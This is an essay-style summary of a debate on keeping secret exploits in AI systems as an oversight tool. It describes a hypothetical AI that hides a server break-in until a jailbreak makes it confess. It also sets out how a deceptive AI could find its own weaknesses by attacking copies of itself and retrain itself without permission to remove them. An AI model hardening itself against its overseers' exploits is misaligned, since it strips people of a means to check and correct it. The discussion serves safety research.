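The essay distinguishes the main AI system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it. The greatest concern it raises is that the main system will exploit the helpers. A commenter replied that weaknesses in the main system could be useful. For instance, if an AI had secretly broken into a server, investigators might use a jailbreak to make it admit this. They suggested making AI systems resistant to most attacks while deliberately leaving a few weaknesses, ideally secret ones.

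Adam Gleave agreed that such weaknesses could be desirable in the main system, but warned that criminals or other AI systems might exploit them too. Gleave thought this risk might be acceptable if the system had no connection to the outside world, and imagined planting weaknesses that would be extremely hard to find without knowing how they were made. But if robustness is achievable in practice, Gleave expected advanced AI systems eventually to improve themselves until they had it. There might be only a short period when an AI was dangerous and deceptive enough to require these tests but could not yet remove its own weaknesses, though even then the tests could provide an early warning.

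The two agreed more than this summary may suggest. The commenter also thought that solving robustness would probably do more good than harm, and recognised that people would need the exploits most once AI systems could already retrain themselves without permission.

The commenter's plan to hold an exploit in reserve depends on secrecy. If the exploit appears in the AI's training data or in records it can read, the AI has an example to train against. But secrecy may not be enough, because a capable system could find the weakness itself by attacking its own copies. Sotala's account of a program that tests thousands of altered copies describes much of what the system would need to do this. Sotala also expected that if digital minds can easily change themselves, people's understanding of them may go out of date faster than people can update it. Those changes could make a secret exploit useless.

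In Gleave's scenario, the AI needs access to its own parameters, enough computing power, and examples of attacks or a way to generate them. The AI may also need to be willing to change itself. Sotala warns that altering its own motivations may make a mind worse at pursuing its original goals. Retraining against attacks could have unintended effects of this kind, so a cautious AI might test each change at length before adopting it, and this would give people more time.

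Self-hardening also works only if robustness is achievable. The closest existing experiment is KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence, though people directed the process. The defences stopped the known attacks, but new ones could still be found. An AI limited to similar methods might stop the exploits people had prepared but remain vulnerable to others. People would then need to find a new exploit quickly, in a system that had just changed and might not let them experiment freely.

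*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives a subjective 20% chance that robustness will be solved before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never will be. If it is solved beforehand, people would have little opportunity to use exploits against such an AI. If it is solved afterwards, they would have a limited period to do so, as Gleave described. If it is never solved, exploits could remain useful indefinitely, but criminals and hostile AI systems could keep using them too.

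According to the essay, cryptographers once faced a similar contest. Codebreakers defeated one method after another for decades, including a 1975 standard broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, has held up so far. If AI researchers make a comparable discovery, attackers may lose their advantage permanently. However, the odds don't directly indicate how useful an exploit will be, because the essay counts robustness as solved once nobody can practically cause a catastrophe by exploiting a system. An AI could meet that standard and still reveal a secret under the right questioning.

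Developers can influence how long people have before an AI removes its own weaknesses. An AI without access to its own parameters, training programs or spare computing power can't retrain itself, even if it knows about a weakness. People who want to keep exploits as a last resort therefore have good reason to limit that access first, and to keep records of their exploits where the AI can't read them.
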